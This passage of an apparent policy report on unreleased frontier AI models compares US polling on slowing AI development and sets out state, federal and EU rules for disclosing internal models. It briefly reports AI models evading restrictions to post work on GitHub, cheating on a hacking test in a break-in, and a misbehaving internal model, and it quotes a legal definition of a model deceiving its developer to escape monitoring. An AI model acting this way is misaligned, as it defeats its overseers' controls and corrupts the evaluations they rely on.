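People inside the industry also began to make public demands. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed the disclosure, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to excerpts in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote the same day that development was becoming too fast for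 the company to keep safe.

Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was a smaller step than the essay's title suggests, since an evaluator can watch a training run without slowing it. The commitment could still reduce the visibility gap if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

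The Hugging Face break-in may not have been what changed insiders' minds. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, says attitudes among the laboratory staff he knows began to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. That would be before the break-in. This is one person's impression, but it fits the hidden-frontier argument, in which people who can see the newest models become alarmed first and everyone else hears about it later. Amodei's essay came about three months after June, and the Axios report about five months after.

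### When someone chooses to speak

Unreleased models set off the reactions to both Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that people respond only to what they can use. Supporters of the hidden-frontier argument can reasonably reply that the public learned about those models because Anthropic chose to announce Mythos and Hugging Face chose to report the intrusion. If both companies had kept quiet, the release lag would have mattered much more.

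The earlier formula can include this. Let A(t) be the highest level of capability that announcements, leaks and incidents have convincingly revealed by date t. The public then perceives

P(t) = max{C(t − L) − D, A(t)}.

When nobody speaks publicly, the first term determines when people react. In the earlier example, the delay was 5.6 months. Announcing a capability six weeks after first internal use, as happened with Mythos, would cut it to about 1.4 months. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, Australia's prime minister could not respond until his office heard about it in September.

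Companies might conclude from Anthropic's experience that openness leads to government restrictions. Within ten weeks of Anthropic disclosing Mythos, officials had asked it to limit access and then ordered it to cut off foreign users of two related models. However, even after its own restricted release in June, OpenAI warned the public in August that Astra might reach its highest danger rating. There was no obvious decline in openness, at least about hacking capabilities.

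Public attention to a model is also not enough to bring about limits. The mathematical result OpenAI announced in May drew attention to its long-horizon model but revealed nothing about how the model behaved. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use although, as Transformer points out, it had no legal duty to do so. An OpenAI employee said the withdrawal came "at expense to internal acceleration". This was a small slowdown, and the public learned of it only after it had ended.

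### The Axios report

On 24 November Mills publicly described private models but did not point to a product, a test result or a victim. Democrats responded within hours. IBTimes UK reported that Casar called for oversight and Schatz complained about delay. Casar also said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Neera Tanden, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that companies should not release technology they can't control. Her remark shows a weakness in the public debate, because the report was largely about models that the companies were already using but had not released.

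Statements by insiders can therefore prompt a reaction without any public release, but they are easier to dismiss than a published test or a hacked company. Freedom Bunker, reposting the story, called it "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Sceptics can say the same of any anonymous warning from a company that benefits when people think its products are powerful.

It is too early to judge what the report will lead to, because only ten days had passed by 4 December and the politicians whom IBTimes UK quotes all belong to a party that won't control Congress until January. The story also competed for attention with the previous day's news about Nvidia, and Casar compared the importance of the two. Nvidia's board had just reinstated chief executive Jensen Huang after a scandal over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. House members from both parties launched an AI Safety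 and Innovation Caucus in November, but the Axios report probably didn't cause it, because forming a caucus usually takes longer than a few days.

### The midterms, data centres and jobs

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, three weeks before the Axios report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Four years earlier, legislators had treated the subject as a specialist matter.

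The poll doesn't show that voters were reacting to frontier capability. It asked about AI and data centres together, and people can object to a data centre because of electricity bills, water or land without having any view of the models it runs. Many successful candidates made promises about data centres and digital surveillance, and Lau and colleagues say it is still unclear what lawmakers will do with their apparent mandate on AI.

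Data centres reverse the usual problem of visibility because companies have to build them before they can train the models that will use them. Local residents may therefore object to a data centre a year or more before anyone could be alarmed by the abilities of the frontier model it was built for. If their opposition led to strict limits on construction, it would slow frontier development by reducing computing power, and the visibility gap would have little to do with it.

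Job losses could have a similar effect. A worker replaced by a public model can object to AI without knowing what OpenAI keeps private, and a worker laid off because of a weak economy may blame AI too. Pressure over jobs depends on how widely businesses use AI, which can increase for years after a model's release. So two countries with the same frontier models could face very different political pressure.

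The result can also be explained without AI. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002. The Nvidia scandal broke five days before the vote, and the Hugging Face break-in, the news of the Medicare breach and OpenAI's September pause all came within the preceding four months. One national election isn't enough to separate these causes. Comparing places with and without large data centres would help, as would polling people separately about construction, jobs and dangerous models.

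Whatever caused the election result, it gave Democrats an opening to investigate AI companies. They promised to do so, including by examining how the companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many trees the subpoenas would take. Democrats have not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs oppose one because it would take work away from their committees.

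### What slowed down, and who decided

Bank meetings, Senate investigations and election results don't slow AI development by themselves. The table separates actions that affected development from those that only changed who could use a model.

| Action in 2026 | Timing | Who decided | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew a misbehaving internal model | Spring | OpenAI | Some |
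| Mythos Preview withheld from the public | From 7 April | Anthropic, possibly with officials | None known |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | 12 June–1 July | Commerce Department | Little; some staff lost access |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved customers | 26 June–9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | None known |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Yes |
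| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Yes, in part |
| Meta delayed its Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | None known |
| OpenAI paused other work with tools on its strongest models | Announced by 25 September | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model | Undisclosed | Anthropic | Yes |

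Every action that clearly slowed development was a company's own decision, while government action mostly changed who could use a finished model. Companies acted after incidents or worrying internal tests, and the first did so before the public knew anything was wrong. It is somewhat reassuring that the people who knew the most about frontier capabilities were the first to slow down, but they also decided when each pause would end.

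The pauses were short. At 15 points a year, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.6 points even if all its progress had stopped for two weeks in August. The September pause was broader, but OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale on 17 November, so the restrictions on tool use had presumably ended for that model within eight weeks. Other companies kept making progress throughout, and a pause at one company doesn't slow the frontier much if a rival is only a month or two behind.

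Officials had plenty of information by then. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that senior administration officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The meetings ended in a voluntary agreement with six companies and a new executive order on 29 September. At the announcement, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

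Trump publicly opposed slowing AI. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI. He made all three statements after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei's essay and OpenAI's pauses, so ignorance of frontier AI can't fully explain his opposition.

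The new Congress could try to act without Trump. A bill to slow development would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

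## What opinion surveys show about knowledge and demand for a slowdown

Republicans in Congress would be more likely to break with Trump over AI if their own voters demanded it. According to the hidden-frontier argument, voters don't demand it because they haven't seen the strongest models. If so, support for slower development should have been low when most people knew only the first chatbots and grown as they learned more.

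### The majority of 2023

Support for a slowdown was already high in 2023. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports an online YouGov survey of 1,001 American voters, conducted on 18–21 July and released in August. In the survey, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

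The institute campaigns for caution, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, quotes the statement that 72% chose: "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence". It gives 12% for the opposite statement, not 8%, but a large majority favors a slowdown either way.

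GPT-4, the strongest model known to exist, had been on sale to the public for four months by then. Most voters wanted slower development without any revelation about a secret model. Many people in the industry were less cautious. At the time, Vox quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who saw in the results "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". When Amodei, the head of Clark's company, called for pacing in 2026, he moved towards a view that most voters had expressed three years earlier.

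Other questions asked that year produced smaller majorities, or none. When Public First, a research company, included the option of keeping AI development at about the same pace, 33% wanted to slow it, 39% chose the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain.

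Answers to questions about a pause varied just as much. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. When the AI Policy Institute proposed a "legally enforced pause" on advanced research, support was 49%. Far more people wanted slower AI than faster AI in 2023, but the size of the gap depended on the question.

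### Why the polls do not form a trend

Later polls can look like a continuation of the 2023 result. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported that year's Axios Harris poll, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll. The 2026 figures come from four more polls: a second Fox poll (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a YouGov poll for *The Economist* (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

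| Poll | Date | People asked | Choice offered | Slower, or too fast | Faster, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if slower, or develop it rapidly despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
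| Fox News | January 2026 | Registered voters | Too quickly, right pace or too slowly | 59% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Too quickly, right pace, too slowly or not sure | 63% | 2% |
| Economist and YouGov | May 2026 | American public | Whether the pace is too fast | 71% | — |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 8% |

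The share of voters choosing the cautious answer was about 20 points lower in the second Fox News poll than in the first, taken about a month earlier. Voters' views probably didn't change that much in a month. The December poll made them choose between care and speed, with no option for people content with the current pace. In January, when "right pace" was an option, a third of voters chose it. The January poll also asked about the use of AI, not its development.

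Polls that ask similar questions can be hard to compare if they offer different answer options. Pew found in February that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers covered nearly everyone. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 75% in Pew's poll and about 65% in AP-NORC's. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from these two polls either that opinion was unchanged or that the share fell by ten points.

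*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure, from less than two weeks later, was 14 points higher. Part of that difference could be a real rise, because news of the Medicare breach broke on the day AP-NORC began interviewing. But AP-NORC polled all adults rather than only voters, and different organisations wrote the questions.

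### Questions that pollsters repeated

Showing a trend requires a repeated question, and the best one available comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The question's wording changed slightly after the first survey.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
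| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose only from 26% to 33% over the same eight months, so the jump in concern did not depend on most people becoming well informed. Concern then stayed level for three years.

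Concern about AI stayed level between 2023 and 2026, which is hard to fit with the simple version of the hidden-frontier argument. Over that period, companies released much better models and far more people tried them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. If three years of visible progress did not increase concern, seeing the next model a few months sooner might not either.

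Answers to other repeated questions also show little steady change. In surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. But the share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it may miss the fear of someone who is calm about chatbots but frightened of a model that breaks into computers. It also can't measure growing intensity, because a person who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 has no stronger answer to give in 2026. The same is true of people who answered "too fast". The latest Pew survey ended before the Hugging Face break-in.

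### What people know about frontier AI

Many Americans know little even about the public part of the AI industry. In a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a watchdog group, 44% of respondents had no opinion of OpenAI's Sam Altman, compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. People with no opinion of Altman may still know what his company's models can do, but probably few of them follow the release of system cards.

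Pew Research Center (2026) came closer to testing knowledge of the frontier when it asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Only 12% chose the United States and 36% chose China, while 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were unsure. The strongest models with published scores are American, and anyone can look up those scores, so secrecy can't explain this mistake. The belief that China is ahead could also weaken demand for a slowdown, because it makes Trump's argument about losing to China more persuasive.

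In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, barely changed from 47% a year earlier. But people who don't know the details don't always underestimate AI. A slight majority in the same survey thought it was developing faster than they had expected. The survey was conducted in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

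The public did not clearly underestimate AI in 2023. The surveys in AI Impacts' review put human-level AI about five years away, close to what Kokotajlo expected in 2025. AI Impacts thinks people didn't really believe this, because most did not expect AI to take their own jobs soon and many ranked other threats higher. Answers also changed a lot with the framing. The share who thought AI was already smarter than humans was 6%, 10% or 22%, depending on the survey. Specialists were hardly reliable judges either, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised superforecasters and mathematicians.

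By October 2026, the public had a fairly good idea of which AI danger was most immediate. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was the highest share for any risk in the article, above job losses (65%) and human extinction (33%). People worried about what Mythos could do without having access to it, but nobody can tell how much the summer's break-ins contributed without an earlier survey using the same question.

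### Opinion before and after Mythos

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of interviews with American adults that happened to fall before and after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The first wave, from 17 February to 20 March, had 1,330 respondents, and the second, from 16 June to 19 July, had 1,320. This is a much better comparison than two separate polls, because the questions were the same and 1,241 people took part in both waves.

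| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 40% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Despite the official alarm over Mythos, the share of adults who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI barely changed, from 78% to 76%. Demand for regulation may have grown a little or not at all, though the interval allows for a rise of up to seven points. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in the same four months.

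No survey question included the name Mythos, so the results can't show how many people had heard of it. Most respondents had also wanted more regulation beforehand, so support had less room to grow. Still, officials had reacted to Mythos at once, without visible public pressure. Pressure from a small, well-informed group can work without a change in mass opinion.

The survey also groups people by how often they use AI. It has no question about whether they pay, so it allows only a rough comparison of free and paid users.

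| June–July 2026 | Never used AI in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 53% | 76% | 91% |
| Expects a negative effect on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Thinks government does too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users have heard the most and are the least pessimistic. The difference in views on regulation is small enough to be chance, but the 25-point difference in pessimism is not. People who dislike AI probably avoid it, which would produce this pattern even if using AI changed nobody's mind. But if using it does reassure people, giving everyone better models could reduce demand for a slowdown. That possibility counts against the AI Futures Project's expectation that broad public use will help society react. Its case would then depend on people seeing what models do without instructions, which ordinary use seldom shows.

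### How much weight voters give to AI

If a majority wanted slower AI in 2023 and got almost nothing, low salience may be why. When the AI Policy Institute published its 72% figure, it described AI as "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" because AI had so far had only moderate effects. AI Impacts cites Gallup's 2023 surveys, in which fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem.

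A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a share w of voters choose a candidate by AI policy alone, and they divide 72 to 8 like everyone else. A candidate who promises a slowdown, against an opponent who promises to speed up, then gains

net gain = w × (72% − 8%).

If w is 1%, the gain is 0.64 percentage points. Even if new information about hidden models persuaded every voter to want a slowdown, the gain would rise only to one point. If w rose to 10% while opinion stayed the same, the gain would be 6.4 points. A politician deciding whether to oppose the White House would notice that rise in w far more than the change in opinion.

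AI was clearly more important to voters in November 2026 than in 2023, but it is hard to say by how much. Over half of voters in both the CBS News and NBC exit polls said AI was a major factor. However, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were "not the most crucial issue". About nine in ten voters said corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When asked to pick one issue from a list, voters chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

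These figures can't be compared with Gallup's to show growth from under 1% to over 50%, because the questions were different. Gallup asks people to name the most important problem themselves. Voters in the exit polls were asked whether an issue on a list had mattered, and they could call many issues major.

Some of the vote against data centres was probably about AI, though it is weak evidence of what voters think about frontier AI. In one poll that RealClearPolling covered, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. But CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were the ones opposed to having a data centre nearby.

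Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Among Republicans, 54% thought AI was developing too quickly, but Republican candidates have little reason to defy Trump if they see no votes at stake.

Surveys in late 2026 continued to find demand for action. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough (*Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026). Just before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The news site Transformer then ran a series on the 2028 election, which includes Stokel-Walker's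 *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) and a poll headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

Hidden capability may itself be a cause of low salience. Someone who thinks of AI as a homework assistant has little reason to rank it above rent as a political issue, but might rank it first after learning that companies can't contain their newest models. However, salience was also low in 2023, when the public could use the best model then known, and opposition grew fastest over data centres, which people can see. For most voters, effects on their own lives probably matter more than knowledge of frontier capabilities, but the surveys can't rule out that a sufficiently frightening disclosure would be an exception.

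### Separating knowledge from salience

Ordinary polls can't show what people would want if they knew more, because people who know more also differ in other ways. A randomised experiment could show this. Researchers would show one group an ordinary public model, a second group verified evidence about a private one, and a third group a dated account of an incident. They would then ask everyone whether AI development should slow down and which issue mattered most to their vote. If lack of knowledge limits demand for a slowdown, the second group should favour one more often than the first. If low salience limits it, opinion should barely change unless the evidence also makes AI a higher priority for voters.

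Polls from 2023 give weak evidence about whether knowing more about AI increases demand for a slowdown. In one version of the AI Policy Institute's question, 72% wanted to slow down. In a more detailed version, 72% again wanted to slow down, but 15% rather than 8% wanted to speed up, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. After reading short arguments, 82% agreed that "We should go slowly and deliberately". That wording is gentler than "slow down", so the arguments may not explain the higher figure.

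An experiment would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in support for slower development from 64% to 69% would take about 1,400 people in each group, or 4,200 for three groups, which is almost twice the size of the AP-NORC survey. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share who put AI first would take only about 760 in each group. Researchers would also have to question the same people again some weeks later, because Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that alarm fades, and a brief change in opinion would not help a bill that takes a year to pass.

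## What the rules require companies to disclose about internal models

An experiment that gave voters verified evidence about a private model would need a company to supply that evidence. By December 2026, a few laws had begun to limit what companies could withhold. California's was in force, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025. All three cover internal deployment to some extent, but most of what companies must report about it goes to regulators, not the public.

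Every disclosure rule has a trigger, the event that requires a company to report. The trigger can be a model's training, internal use or release, or an incident. A rule triggered only by release doesn't require a company to disclose anything about a model it keeps private. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the American and European rules of 2025 treat internal use. The table sets those rules beside Illinois's newer law, Senate Bill 315.

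| Rule | Trigger | What the company must report | Deadline | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law, in force) | Being a large developer | Its general plan for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Public |
| | Release to outside users | Summary of risk assessments and their results | By the release date | Public |
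| | Internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Regulator |
| | Critical safety incident | Date, description, and whether it involved internal use | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Regulator or other authority |
| New York RAISE Act (law, from 1 January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Registration statement | Beforehand, then every two years | Regulator |
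| | Being a large developer, or releasing a model | General plan and transparency report, much as in California | Much as in California | Public |
| | Internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Quarterly | Regulator |
| | Critical safety incident | Incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | The calendar | Compliance audit by an independent auditor | Yearly | The auditor, at least |
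| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (law, with a voluntary code) | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Notice that the model has passed the threshold | Two weeks | Regulator |
| | Putting a model on the market | Detailed report on the model's abilities and risks | By the release date | Regulator |
| | Serious incident at any stage | Incident report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Regulator |

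Only release obliges a company to tell the public about a particular model.

### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the most detailed rules on internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

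Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. A limited release counts, so Anthropic had to publish a summary of its risk assessments in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners but not to the public. However, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does letting the company's own staff use it.

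For internal use, the company instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, but the law also accepts "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Because the duty covers only assessments, a company that has not yet assessed a new model has nothing to summarise, although its published plan must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

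Even under a strict quarterly schedule, staff could use a new model for almost three months before the state received a summary that covered it. In 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six weeks after its staff began using it, so the public could have heard of the model before the regulator did. At 15 points of progress a year, a three-month delay would leave nearly four points of progress undisclosed to the state.

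The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, and the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. Legislators justified this by finding that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since a company that expected its risk assessment to become public would probably write a vaguer one.

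SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers statements about internal models, which gives those statements some legal weight, but it does not require companies to make any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large.

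Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents get legal protection if they report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The new protections do not cover reports to journalists, so they would not apply to employees who spoke to Axios.

### Why the incident deadlines would have caught little

The California deadline looks much shorter than the median of 84 days that the public waited to learn of the 2026 incidents, but it applies only to sufficiently serious incidents and starts when the company discovers one.

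SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

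Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the six best-documented incidents, and none came close to $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. OpenAI's long-horizon model evaded its restrictions to post its work on GitHub but didn't try to hide it, so a lawyer could argue that it deceived nobody. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because the models were trying to cheat, but on a test of their hacking ability rather than their honesty. That ambiguity helps explain why Transformer doubted that state laws required OpenAI to report the break-in.

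Even if the Medicare breach had qualified as an incident that had to be reported, a regulator would have heard about it 57 to 69 days after it happened. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, so its report would have been due by 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. Those deadlines are two to four weeks earlier than 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the Australian agency, but the law would not have required the regulator to tell Australia or the public. Deadlines would have made even less difference to Anthropic's earliest case, which the company took at least 85 days to find and then published within a week.

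### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, while California has no registry. However, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the New York law, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

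Illinois relies more on outside inspection. *United States*, a survey of the rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that companies there will face annual independent audits of their compliance from 2028. An auditor with access to company records could learn about internal models that appear in no public document. But at the current rate of 15 points a year, the frontier will advance by about 16 points between December 2026 and January 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

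Two recently signed California laws also prepare for outside checks, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law by itself requires companies to tell the public about an internal model.

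The EU AI Act could cover internal models, but only through a chain of definitions. It applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying the system for the company's own use. The Act mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. But one of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the legal articles, treats a model as placed on the market once a company builds it into a system that goes into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models with tools and network access would therefore be covered. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption covers a model that speeds up the development of commercial products, but its limits are untested.

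Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but they must submit the detailed report on a model only when they place that model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that until then, European regulators mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

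Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues read the Code more broadly. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they list it with the two state laws as requiring risk reports on internal use. Their guide offers companies one format for all three. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. For most models, that would be sooner than a fixed quarterly date. Companies would share some contents only with regulators, mainly indicators of whether an employee could misuse the model. If companies adopted the guide, regulators would learn more, and the public might see a summary.

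### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three gaps that let internal models escape oversight. Their analysis dates from January 2026, before the incidents of that summer.

California and New York both expect companies to review risks before they use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the model's work. If 30 researchers spend two months using a new model to run experiments, their company can call this testing and plausibly claim that extensive use has not begun, even though the model is already helping to build its successor.

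A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar problem. It would ban companies from deploying a model that has not gone through the government's evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model kept in-house.

A one-time assessment of an internal model can quickly go out of date. A company can change the model every day because no customers depend on it staying the same, whereas regulators are used to products that change when a new version goes on sale. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts throughout February with more training, new tools and new connections to other systems. By March it may be far more capable, but none of the changes would require a new disclosure if the company judged each one to be minor.

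If a company ignored any gain of less than one point, it could ignore twelve half-point gains that together improved the model by six points, or nearly five months of progress at 15 points a year. The EU Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more computing power to run on, but the company still decides which changes are material.

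Regulators can learn about a model on sale from users, researchers and journalists, but they depend on the company for information about an internal model. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask, so a company could run a powerful internal system for years without hearing from them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plants, and with drugs, where companies submit trial plans and results before a product goes on sale.

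New York's registry lists developers but not their models. Since January, OpenAI and Anthropic have both revealed unreleased models, so officials know whom to ask. But they still can't independently check the answers, because both state laws call for summaries rather than the underlying test data.

### The federal position on 4 December 2026

Congress has passed none of the proposals for mandatory federal rules. The table gives the status of the main measures.

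| Measure | Status | What companies would report or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary for companies | Government access to models up to 30 days before outside partners |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls and an external auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill | Published model information, incident reports and independent audits |
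| Revised FRONTIER Act | Draft | The same kinds of duty, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps to build new AI |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, in outline | Safety plans, incident reports and greater transparency |
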